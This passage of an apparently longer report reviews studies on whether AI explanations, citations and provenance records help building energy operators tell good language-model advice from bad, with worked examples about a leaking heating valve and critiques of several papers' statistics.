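The high figures for wrong answers partly reflect the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer was often the more intuitive one.

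Explanations raised the share of right answers that participants followed by about 9 percentage points and the share of wrong answers they followed by about 7, averaged over replies with and without sources. When a reply had an explanation but no sources, participants rated its justification almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51).

An explanation also discouraged further questions. When replies had no sources, including an explanation cut the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%. A building manager who is satisfied with the overcooling explanation has little reason to ask what else could warm the air, and not asking could be expensive.

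Sources had a more useful effect. When replies had no explanation, adding sources led people to follow wrong answers less often, by 10 percentage points, and right answers more often, by 6. The increase for right answers was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was. All the links were real and relevant, so the result may not hold for a tool that cites the wrong manual.

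Most participants never opened a link. Overall, participants opened links in only 26% of the cases where they were available, compared with 64% in the think-aloud study, where a researcher was watching. If building operators behave similarly, a supervised trial will overstate how much they check in ordinary work. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that difference may be because more careful people clicked more.

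Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. In one, the model wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. Participants still followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain some of this gap. An operator would probably find it harder to spot a contradiction between a valve signal on the first page of a long diagnosis and a temperature on the third than one within a single paragraph.

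Sources alone gave the most right answers in this test, but only because Theta was so often wrong. If a model is right with probability q and people follow it at the rates in the table, then

share right with sources only = 0.734q + 0.318(1 − q)

share right with explanation and sources = 0.799q + 0.231(1 − q)

The two are equal when q is about 0.57. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people would get 69% of answers right using sources alone, 74% using the combination, and 90% by accepting every answer unread. They would probably also follow such a model more often once they had got to know it.

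Counting right answers ignores what they are worth. In the earlier control sequence example, the advice was right 80% of the time, right advice was worth €1,000 and wrong advice cost €3,000. At the rates in the table, adding an explanation to the sources would gain €52 per piece of advice because people would accept more right advice (0.8 × 0.065 × €1,000), but lose €52 because they would also accept more wrong advice (0.2 × 0.087 × €3,000). With these figures, the explanation is worth nothing on average, and it would lose money if mistakes cost any more.

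### Putting a controller's calculations into words

A language model can also explain the output of another program. In *Large Language Model-Based Interpretable Machine Learning Control in Building Energy Systems*, Zhang and Chen (2024) used one to explain the output of a cooling controller for a simulated 511 m² office in Tucson, Arizona. Two neural networks in the controller predict a room's temperature and its cooling power. Each hour, the controller uses these predictions to choose setpoints for the next two hours, aiming to keep cooling power low and avoid a penalty during a demand response event, when the building must keep its power below a limit for an hour. The controller may cool the room beforehand to help meet that limit.

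A neural network gives only a number, such as 1,900 W, with no reasons. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the difference between this number and the network's average prediction among the inputs. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every group of inputs that excludes i, |S| is the size of S, and v is the prediction when only the inputs in the group are known. The formula averages how much adding input i to the group changes the prediction, over every possible order of adding the inputs.

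Suppose a network has two inputs, outdoor temperature and setpoint, and its average prediction is 1,500 W. The prediction is 2,100 W if only the outdoor temperature is known, 1,400 W if only the setpoint is known, and 1,900 W if both are known. The outdoor temperature adds 600 W if it comes first and 500 W if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, +550 W. The setpoint changes the prediction by −100 W if it comes first and −200 W if it comes second, so its value is −150 W. The two values add up to 400 W, the difference between the average prediction and the prediction with both inputs known.

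Zhang and Chen's software sends the Shapley values to GPT-3.5, which writes a paragraph about the three most influential inputs. The software then places this paragraph in a template with the controller's predictions and setpoints. It uses one template for hours with pre-cooling before an event, one for hours when an event is coming but the controller does not pre-cool, and one for ordinary hours. Operators can ask questions about the resulting document.

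The numbers are available, so a reader can check the text against them. In one published example, the average prediction is 1,545 W and the Shapley values add 520 W, so the network predicted about 2,065 W. GPT-3.5 correctly identified the three largest contributions but gave the 1,545 W average as the prediction. An operator who trusted its explanation would expect a quarter less cooling power than the network predicted.

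In a more worrying example, strong sunshine had a Shapley value of −302 W, meaning it lowered the predicted cooling power, although sunshine normally warms a building. GPT-3.5 called this counterintuitive and suggested that solar energy often generates renewable power, which could offset the energy for cooling. The case study describes no solar panels, and their electricity would not reduce the heat that the cooling system has to remove. The value could have been a sign that the network had learned something wrong. Zhang and Chen hope their method will help people detect such predictions, but here GPT-3.5's explanation gave the operator a reason to ignore one.

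They report that GPT-3.5 chose the correct version of the template in all 744 hours of the simulated month. The choice only required comparing a power limit and a setpoint with fixed thresholds, which a few lines of ordinary code could do. They checked the explanations and answers for only three days and found that the reasons given for the choice of template were correct. No operators took part, so the study can't show whether the text helps anyone notice a bad control decision or only makes them more comfortable with the controller.

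The sample question for the question-and-answer function was what would happen if the operator ignored the event and kept the setpoint at 26 °C. GPT-3.5 answered that cooling power might be higher than necessary and could exceed the limit. The controller had already calculated this case, because every hour it compares all 25 combinations of setpoints for the two hours. Giving the predicted power without pre-cooling alongside the 1,311 W limit would have made the answer much easier to check.

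### More confidence without better decisions

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether written explanations improve judgements about energy forecasts. A machine-learning program predicted the weekly electricity use of a house near Paris, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned its Shapley values into short explanations. The same two language models then made 2,730 judgements about the forecasts in place of human readers, so the results are not direct evidence about people.

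In one task, the models estimated how far off each forecast was. They chose the right error range 41.7% of the time from the data alone and 39.2% of the time when they also had an explanation. Three other tasks also showed no significant gain in accuracy, but they covered 60 weeks at most, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

One experiment replaced some explanations with text about a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the mismatched one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence more than its content did. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the rise with mismatched text narrowly missed statistical significance.

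The clearest result came from a test in which the researchers corrupted the record of past consumption, making it too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones, and reran the forecasts. The models then had to classify each forecast as reliable or unreliable.

| Classified correctly | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound forecasts | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Forecasts from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

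The explanations described the Shapley values for the corrupted data as if nothing was wrong. An explanation can describe the forecasting program accurately and still mislead if the program used false readings. A faulty temperature sensor could cause the same problem in a building. The explanation would correctly state that the controller reacted to a high room temperature reading, and an operator might find this so sensible that they don't check the sensor.

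In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 online participants seven charts that explained the output of prediction programs, on subjects such as credit risk, bicycle rental and defective circuit boards. Each participant saw every chart with and without an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

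Truss and colleagues found that almost all of the rise in trust was associated with the rise in perceived understanding. They acknowledge that this understanding could have been real or an illusion. The study cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved, because participants made no decisions and nobody tested whether they understood the charts.

Their instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol may also have inflated trust. They asked it to end each explanation by describing how the chart helps users, and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about circuit boards mentioned that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. Some participants may have trusted the prediction more because of this reported improvement than because they understood the chart.

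### Does checkability settle the dispute?

Researchers disagreed about the value of explanations before language models became common. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used three datasets to test people working with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right. Bansal and colleagues note that earlier studies had found a benefit from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team. Anything that makes people follow the AI more often will then tend to raise their scores.

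In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) conclude that over-reliance, or following an AI's wrong predictions, is at least partly "a strategic choice" in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against its benefit. When the task was hard, participants who saw explanations used them and followed wrong predictions less often than participants who saw only the predictions. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when participants could earn a bonus for good performance.

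The same explanation can make a check cheaper and make an error seem less likely. In the earlier example, where one diagnosis in five was wrong and a mistake cost €250, the operator reasonably skipped a perfect test that cost €60. An explanation that points to two readings on the BMS cuts the cost of checking to €10, which makes the check worth doing. But if it also convinces the operator that the chance of error is only 3%, the check seems to prevent an average loss of just €7.50. The operator then skips it, although it would still save €40 on average.

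Fok and Weld propose that explanations help only as far as they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. Their theory fits both sets of findings, but they devised it to make sense of conflicting results that already existed, and Fok had also worked on Bansal's study. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how easy the explanations were to understand, which is not quite the same as how easy they were to check. The overcooling story, for example, is easy to understand but gives the manager nothing to test.

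*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) seems to support the theory but doesn't really test it. In this small experiment, 30 people accepted or rejected plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Participants judged an average of 1.76 out of 2 plans correctly with explanations that identified the faulty step, compared with 1.52 without explanations, while their trust hardly changed. But the explanations also revealed in advance whether the plan was correct, whereas participants without explanations had to decide before finding out.

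Kim's results suggest that making an answer easy to check is not enough to get people to check it. Participants could have found the error about Brazil by comparing two numbers in the reply, and could have opened the sources with one click, but most did neither. They received the same $3.75 however many questions they got right, so they had little to gain from checking. That agrees with the effect of the bonus in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues. A contractor on a fixed fee also has little to gain from checking.

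Checkability reconciles the two findings reasonably well if people also have a reason to check. In a building, how checkable an explanation is depends heavily on the question. If the explanation is a leaking valve, a measurement can confirm or rule it out the same day. An explanation of why a heat pump will pay for itself in nine years may be checkable only in parts, such as the contractor's price, the floor area and last year's bills. The future saving remains a forecast, and a well-written explanation can make it seem more certain than it is.

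## Provenance: sources, data trails and displays that can be inspected

Provenance is the record of the documents, data and calculations that advice is based on, while an explanation gives the reasons for the advice. For the leaking valve, "the air warms across the heating coil" is a reason. Its provenance would list the two sensors, the hours and the readings, so an operator could look up the same numbers in the BMS.

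### What a full record contains

Software can build the record while the model works. When a manager asks about an air-handling unit, the software first notes which unit it is. If it searches manuals or standards, it stores the name and version of each document and the passage it gave the model. If the model writes a database query, the software saves the query and the rows that came back. A separate program does the arithmetic, and the software keeps the formula, the inputs and the result. The model then writes its answer and links each claim to an entry in the record.

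Software should write these entries, because a model that is asked afterwards where its advice came from may cite a manual it was never given.

The table shows a record for a correct diagnosis of the valve, made with ASHRAE's test for a leaking heating coil. The unit (AHU-3) and its readings are invented.

| Part | Entry | Errors it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Why is AHU-3 heating and cooling at once?", 14 April, 15:20 | The model answered a different question or repeated the manager's guess |
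| Equipment | AHU-3, with the model numbers of the unit and its heating valve | The evidence concerns other equipment |
| Document | ASHRAE Guideline 36, with its version and the passage on the test | The passage is invented or outdated, or does not support the claim |
| Sensors | BMS names of the mixed-air temperature, the temperature after the heating coil and the valve's command signal | The model used the wrong sensor or took a command for a measured position |
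| Time range | 14 April, 13:00 to 15:00, nine readings | The data are old or incomplete |
| Query | All readings with the fan on and the valve signal at 0% | The query left out contrary readings or included hours when the valve was open |
| Tool output | All nine rows, averaging 20.0 °C before the coil and 24.0 °C after it | The model misread a number or made one up |
| Calculation | Rise of 4.0 °C; threshold √(3² + 1²) = 3.2 °C | The arithmetic or the assumed sensor error is wrong |
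| Conclusion | "The valve probably leaks", marked as the model's inference | The conclusion goes further than the measurements |

The threshold allows for the larger error of a mixed-air reading. If the model had used the 1.4 °C threshold meant for two accurate sensors, it would have reported a leak after a rise of only 2 °C. An operator who saw only the conclusion could not have spotted that mistake.

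For the original bad advice to raise the setpoint, the software's log would contain only the manager's question and perhaps a general text about setpoints, with no temperatures from either side of the coil. The manager would learn that the advice wasn't based on any measurement of this unit, and could rely on that because the software, rather than the model, produced the log.

A log is also limited, because it shows what the model received but not what it used. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that answers combined cited evidence, search results that the model did not cite, and knowledge from the model's training. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands appear in AI search, warns against treating the citations shown under a chatbot's reply as a complete record of what the software retrieved.

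Some systems divide the work among several programs that pass summaries from one to the next, and citations can get lost along the way. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) labels such errors sentence by sentence. Suppose the final report on the valve states that the air warms by 4 °C while the valve is shut. That sentence needs both the temperatures and the valve signal as sources. If it cites only the temperatures, the paper's label is "insufficient citations". If an earlier summary stated without a citation that the valve was shut, the label is "uncited input reliance". If nothing in the summaries supports the sentence, it is a hallucination. Whoever fixes the system needs these distinctions because each error has to be corrected in a different program.

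### Four ways a source can fail

Language models sometimes cite sources that do not exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not open. Some of those were real pages that had gone offline. The others, 3% to 13% of all addresses, had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete.

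Citations to web addresses that don't open are fairly easy to prevent. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests each address, and the share that did not open fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, although they also class 1.8% of that model's final addresses as probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with the lower figure. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected. In a building the test can be stricter, because the owner knows which manuals are on file and the software can block citations to anything else.

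A source can also exist without supporting the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web citations. Another language model then judged whether each source was on topic and whether it supported the claim. With GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of the sources were on topic, but only 48% of the claims were supported. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported claims, at 77%. A reader who opens a link and sees a page on the right topic has therefore learned little about whether the claim is true.

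When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A manager might well expect a report based on a hundred searches to be better supported than one based on two.

Strict scoring probably explains some of the failures. A citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, and a claim failed if the judging model was uncertain. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgements. Newer models may do better. The test covered web pages and left out tools that search a company's own documents, and there seems to be no comparable figure for equipment manuals.

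The third failure is a correct source that describes different equipment. Suppose the model cites a valve manual that correctly states that a 0% signal closes the valve. But the installer fitted AHU-3 with a valve that opens at 0%, so that hot water keeps the coil from freezing if the control signal fails. Air that warms at 0% is then normal, and there is no leak. The manual exists, supports the claim and is about heating valves, so it would pass all the tests that Onweller and colleagues used. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the model number on the valve with the one in the manual.

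Even with the right document, the sensor data may be mislabelled or stale. The sensor labelled "after heating coil, AHU-3" may be in AHU-4, or it may have frozen at 24.0 °C a week ago. An operator could spot the frozen sensor from nine identical rows, but not from their average. Timestamps reveal stale data if the software stores when the sensor took each reading as well as when the query ran. A wrong label is harder to catch because the record carries the same label. A technician can check it by warming the sensor with a hand and watching which reading rises in the BMS.

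The failures that are hardest to detect automatically may do the most damage. Suppose 5% of citations lead nowhere, 40% of the remaining claims lack support, 5% of the supported claims concern other equipment, and 5% of the rest rely on bad data. Then 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 51% of the cited claims are sound. A program that removed every citation that leads nowhere would raise this to 54%, while removing the unsupported claims would raise it to 86%. The first two rates are within the ranges measured on web citations, and the other two are guesses.

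### A dashboard against an assistant

Many building operators already have a dashboard, which keeps charts and tables on the screen for them to inspect. An assistant fetches data on request and describes them in sentences. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a study of 134 managers recruited online from manufacturing and related industries. The evidence comes from factories, although two of the three tasks concerned energy use.

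Each manager used either a dashboard or an assistant running on GPT-4o, both drawing on the same year of synthetic factory data. The easy task was to find the day in May when the factory's consumption was highest. In the medium task, managers chose the two cutting machines that would benefit most from switching off automatically when idle. In the hard task, they compared more than a dozen indicators, then assigned a maintenance crew, a process crew and a quality crew to three machines of different types. The researchers rated the tasks' complexity at 3, 9 and 31 by counting the pieces of information needed and the links between them.

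| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with assistant | 93% | 87% | 47% |
| Accuracy with dashboard | 86% | 83% | 50% |
| Time with assistant | 81 s | 209 s | 380 s |
| Time with dashboard | 118 s | 181 s | 339 s |
| Assistant's advantage in perceived workload | 1.74 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The last row shows mental workload, measured with a standard questionnaire and given in the units of the researchers' statistical model. The assistant made the work feel easier, but its advantage was half as large on the hard task as on the easy one. Figliè and colleagues write at one point that the advantage disappeared, but their estimate for the hard task still clearly favours the assistant.

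People using the assistant were reliably faster only on the easy task. On the other two, they took longer on average, but the differences could be due to chance. Part of the time saved may also be specific to the experiment. Of the 64 people with the assistant, 29 pasted in some or all of the task text, and they finished about a minute sooner on average than those who did not. Energy managers seldom receive a problem already written out as a question they could paste in.

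Across the three tasks, accuracy averaged 76% with the assistant and 73% with the dashboard, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper is inconsistent about whether the gap on the easy task was statistically significant. For the medium and hard tasks, "accuracy" means agreement with a scoring formula, and Figliè and colleagues accept that other answers may have been reasonable. Managers' self-rated skill with data made no consistent difference. Finding an assistant less tiring than the dashboard is therefore not good evidence that a manager's decisions are better.

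After each task, participants rated how likely they would be to act on the information by itself, after a colleague's second opinion, and after checking it with another analytical tool. The assistant and dashboard groups did not differ reliably on the first two ratings. On the third, the assistant group was more willing to rely on the information than the dashboard group.

Figliè and colleagues suggest that outside checks matter more for a conversational assistant than for a dashboard, where users can see the data for themselves. That is plausible, but the study's ratings measured intended reliance, not behaviour, using new questions that had not been validated. Participants had no second tool, so the study cannot show whether they would have checked the assistant's answers. They did not prefer the assistant to the dashboard as a sole basis for decisions, but they did not reject it either.

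### Explanations of drone alerts

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) did measure behaviour, in an experiment where 57 people reviewed 20 alerts from a program that detects cyberattacks on drones. The paper calls them operators, but the only stated requirement was experience with AI or machine learning. The program was wrong about 6 of the 20 alerts.

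Participants gave a first answer, used whatever support their group had, and then gave a final answer. One group of 19 saw only the program's verdict. A second group had a dashboard that explained the verdict with charts, including Shapley values. The third could ask a language model, Llama 3.1, which described the same explanations in words.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
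| Agreement with the program | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Final answers that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation helped people accept correct verdicts, but also led them to abandon their own correct answers. When participants were right at first and the program was wrong, those with the dashboard kept their answer 29% of the time and those with the conversation 11%. The explanations raised scores to about 70% or slightly higher, and someone who accepted all 20 verdicts unread would have scored 70%.

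Nguyen and colleagues suspect that fluent replies made people less inclined to look at the underlying evidence. Their data fit this explanation but do not establish it. They tested for differences among all three groups together and did not compare the dashboard and conversation groups directly. With 19 people per group and widely scattered scores, the gap between 0.29 and 0.11 could easily be due to chance. Average trust was almost the same in the two groups (4.20 and 4.23), so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the gap even if it is real.

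The dashboard result suggests that displaying the evidence is not enough. These participants saw the explanations as charts on screen, and they still gave up most of their correct answers when the program disagreed.

### Sources that nobody opens

Provenance can help people decide how much to rely on a model's advice if they use it to tell good advice from bad. But a citation may reassure people who never read the source.

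There is good evidence that citations reassure readers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 online participants ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate how much they trusted the answers. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had taken the citations at random from other people's questions. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

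In this experiment, ChatGPT wrote the answer first, and the researchers' software then searched the web for pages that matched it. Even the relevant citations were therefore not the sources of the answer, but they still raised trust. A building assistant that adds manual pages to a finished diagnosis could raise trust in the same way. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a preregistered experiment with a sample representative of the US population, likewise found that links and citations raised trust even when they were incorrect or invented.

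People rarely check the sources. Ding's participants checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or about 10%. They had less trust in the answers they checked, perhaps because they checked answers they already doubted, or because of what they found. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), a preliminary study of 12 students and nine AI assistants, reports the most activity with ChatGPT, where the hover and click rates for references were about 22% and 12%. Most satisfaction ratings were still above 4 out of 5.

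There are fewer figures from workplaces. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) found, in a survey about a human-resources tool, that 52% of respondents never or rarely clicked on the sources and 48% did so sometimes or often. These figures are self-reported, and a wrong answer about leave carries different risks from one about frost protection. A technician who would be held responsible for a burst coil may check more often than a student.

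Trust is not reliance, however, and the experiment by Kim and colleagues found that real, relevant sources made people follow wrong answers less often when the reply had no explanation. Both effects can occur together, and which one dominates depends on how many people open the source. Suppose operators follow 60% of wrong advice when it has no sources. With sources, those who leave them unopened feel reassured and follow 65%, while those who open them follow 20%. If r is the share who open them, then

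wrong advice followed = 0.65(1 − r) + 0.20r

The share of wrong advice that operators follow falls below 60% only when r, the share of operators who open the sources, exceeds 11%. At the 10% in Ding's experiment, adding sources would do slightly more harm than good. At the 26% in Kim's, operators would follow 53% of wrong advice, which is a real improvement. The follow rates are invented, but the calculation shows that adding sources can help in one building and do harm in another where fewer people open them.

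Designers can put the evidence where people will see it without a click. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed interviewees several designs. In one, clicking a citation opened a panel with the relevant excerpt. In another, a "Researched" label expanded to show the number of sources and an overview. Operators can compare an excerpt with the claim, but a source count mostly just reassures them. For the valve, the reply could begin with the decisive readings: valve signal 0%, air at 20.0 °C before the coil and 24.0 °C after it, 14 April, 13:00 to 15:00. Some operators would still miss an error there, just as many of Kim's participants missed a contradiction in the reply itself.

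Parts of a record are useful even if the operator never looks at it. Software can check that the quoted passage is in the manual, that the model numbers match and that the newest reading is recent, and it can hold back a reply that fails any of these checks. If a technician takes the valve apart and finds nothing wrong with it, the engineers can use the record to find out whether the error came from the manual, the sensor or the model's inference. Without the record, they would know only that the advice was wrong, and the next unit with the same sensor label might well get the same diagnosis.

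## Expertise: who can tell good advice from bad

Expertise helps people judge a model's advice. Temperature readings of 20 °C before a heating coil and 24 °C after it, for example, are useful only to someone who knows what they should have been. But expertise includes several kinds of knowledge, and in a large building these often belong to different people.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Domain knowledge is a general understanding of buildings and energy, such as knowing that air should not warm as it passes a coil whose valve is shut. Knowledge of the particular building covers facts that no textbook contains, such as which sensors staff have replaced. Skill with AI tools, which researchers often call AI literacy, includes knowing what information the model had and how to ask it for output that a person can check.

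The table applies these to the leaking valve and the model's wrong advice to raise the supply-air setpoint.

| Kind of knowledge | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | A leak would produce the same symptoms, and the advice does not rule one out | The sensor after the coil reads too high, or this valve opens at a 0% signal |
| Knowledge of the building | The unit dries the air on purpose, or the model used the manual for a valve that the site has since replaced | A higher setpoint will hide the leak on cool days |
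| Skill with AI tools | No temperatures from this unit went into the advice, and the wording of the question may have suggested the answer | Whether a rise of 4 °C across the coil is normal |

A consulting engineer on a first visit would probably suspect the leak. If the unit's sensor were faulty, the engineer might blame a working valve, but a technician who had replaced that sensor twice would not. An analyst who uses language models every day may notice that the reply contains no measurements and ask for a test, but be unable to interpret the result.

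### Eighty-five people playing a homeowner

*Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng, 2026) compared domain knowledge and AI literacy on a household energy task. Between February and May 2025, the researchers asked 85 people to imagine owning a house in Austin, Texas, with a tariff that charges more for electricity at peak hours. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, two months of real consumption data for the appliances in one house. Participants could question it for as long as they liked, and had to find the five changes in behaviour that would reduce the bill most without much loss of comfort.

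Participants had rated their own domain knowledge and AI literacy beforehand, and the researchers split each set of ratings at the median to form four groups. The domain questions covered, for example, whether participants were responsible for their utility bills and how well they understood home energy use. "High" domain knowledge here means above-median confidence about household energy, which is very different from a chief engineer's training.

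The answer key contained five appliances (air conditioning, pool pump, car charger, water heater and dishwasher) and seven strategies for using them differently. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each participant's conclusions with the key, and the researchers checked its results by hand.

| Domain knowledge | AI literacy | People | Average conversation turns | Target appliances found | Reference strategies found |
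|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 28 | 13.2 | 69% | 59% |
| Low | High | 24 | 12.9 | 77% | 62% |
| High | Low | 12 | 13.4 | 63% | 52% |
| High | High | 21 | 10.9 | 76% | 57% |

Most participants wrote short messages and left the analysis to GPT-4o, whose replies were typically about 12 times as long. More than 94% of participants found the air conditioning and the pool pump, so the groups differed mainly in how many of the other three appliances they found.

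The score is only a rough measure of how good a plan was, because each appliance counted equally. By the researchers' figures for power and time in use, the air conditioning used over a hundred times as much electricity in peak hours as the dishwasher. They also rated the washing machine's potential for savings at least as high as the dishwasher's, but left it out of the answer key. A participant who chose the washing machine instead of the dishwasher would have lost a fifth of the marks, even though the answer may have been equally good.

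### Three conversations

Jung and colleagues describe three of the conversations in detail. In one, a participant with low ratings on both scales sent messages averaging 8.5 words and finished in four turns without questioning any suggestion. The final answer matched 80% of the answer key and missed only the dishwasher.

A participant with low domain knowledge and high AI literacy took ten turns and agreed with only 20%. The recommendations in GPT-4o's first reply did not match its own analysis of the data. The participant asked about the tariff's hours, the savings from each appliance and the total for a year, but never whether the recommendations were right, so each answer added detail to the same poor list.

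The participant who reached 100% also took ten turns, but used them differently. This person, who had high ratings on both scales, rejected a suggestion about the refrigerator as impractical, explained why a much warmer house would be uncomfortable, proposed ceiling fans, and asked whether running the pool pump less would affect the water quality. In response, GPT-4o revised its advice and added two measures that were in the key.

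The number of questions people ask a model is a poor sign of how carefully they use its advice. An energy manager advised to raise a setpoint could ask how much the change will save per year, when to introduce it and how to explain it to tenants, and still end up with a detailed plan for the wrong remedy. Asking why air warms across a coil whose valve is shut would test the diagnosis.

The researchers chose these cases for their contrast, so the cases do not show how often each pattern occurs. Neither the participant who scored 80% nor the one who scored 20% challenged GPT-4o, and most of the difference between their scores probably came from luck in how good its first reply was.

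### The claim of an "equalizing effect"

Jung and colleagues suggest that language models have an equalizing effect across levels of expertise, because the four groups behaved so similarly. In their abstract, they report 20 statistical comparisons between the groups, with one significant difference, in the share of target appliances found (p = 0.037). They attribute this difference to AI literacy.

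Chance alone could easily have produced this result. The results table contains 24 comparisons, which at the usual 5% threshold would yield 1.2 false positives on average even if the groups did not differ at all. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 71%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.002. A follow-up test of AI literacy alone gave p = 0.009, which does not meet that threshold either.

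The paper also contradicts itself about which groups did better. One sentence in the results states that participants with low AI literacy found more of the target appliances, and suggests that this is because more experienced AI users followed GPT-4o without checking. But in the table, the groups with high AI literacy found 77% and 76% of the appliances, while the others found 69% and 63%. Mislabelled groups don't explain the discrepancy, because the participant labelled as having low domain knowledge and high AI literacy scored 2.57 out of 5 for domain knowledge and 3.75 for AI literacy. The conclusion agrees with the table, so the sentence is probably a mistake. Elsewhere, the paper credits AI-literate participants with interpreting the output better. It therefore offers a plausible explanation for either result, but the data confirm neither explanation.

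The lack of a significant difference also doesn't rule out a benefit from domain knowledge. The group with high domain knowledge and low AI literacy had only 12 members, and their average of 63% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 72%. Combining the groups gives a somewhat more precise estimate. On the published averages, participants with high domain knowledge found 71% of the target appliances and those with low domain knowledge found 73%. The interval for that difference runs from about 9 points worse to 6 points better for those with high domain knowledge. Domain knowledge could therefore have a benefit about two thirds as large as the 9-point difference that Jung and colleagues attribute to AI literacy.

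*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* interprets a similar result more cautiously. The study tested 42 orthopaedic physicians before and after help from language models and found no significant difference in benefit by seniority (p = 0.10). It cautions against taking this as evidence that senior and less senior physicians benefited equally.

A larger study with the same design would still not show that GPT-4o has an equalizing effect, because nobody did the task without it. The groups might have scored about the same as each other using a spreadsheet instead, which would have left little gap for GPT-4o to narrow.

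The experiment also gave participants little chance to use any expertise they had. They could not open the raw data, so even a knowledgeable person had no independent way to check GPT-4o's figures. None of them lived in the house, so they lacked details a resident might know, such as that the car has to be ready by six in the morning or that the pool pump already has a timer.

### When the advice is wrong

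Experts and novices can look alike as long as the advice is right. For example, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

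| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced groups differed by less than 3 points when the suggestions were right and by almost 26 points when they were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The suggestions came from a simulated system rather than a language model, but the comparison suggests caution about Jung's result, because a study that does not deliberately include wrong advice may miss much of what expertise contributes.

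*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a similar advantage among volunteers who judged whether blood was flowing or stalled in videos of mouse brains. Highly proficient volunteers could generally tell when to follow a simulated AI, and usually maintained or improved their accuracy. Novices improved but did not become as accurate as the AI. Results varied most among volunteers who were about as accurate as the AI, with its recommendations helping some and harming others. Inkpen and colleagues measured proficiency on the task itself, which is better evidence of skill than a self-rating.

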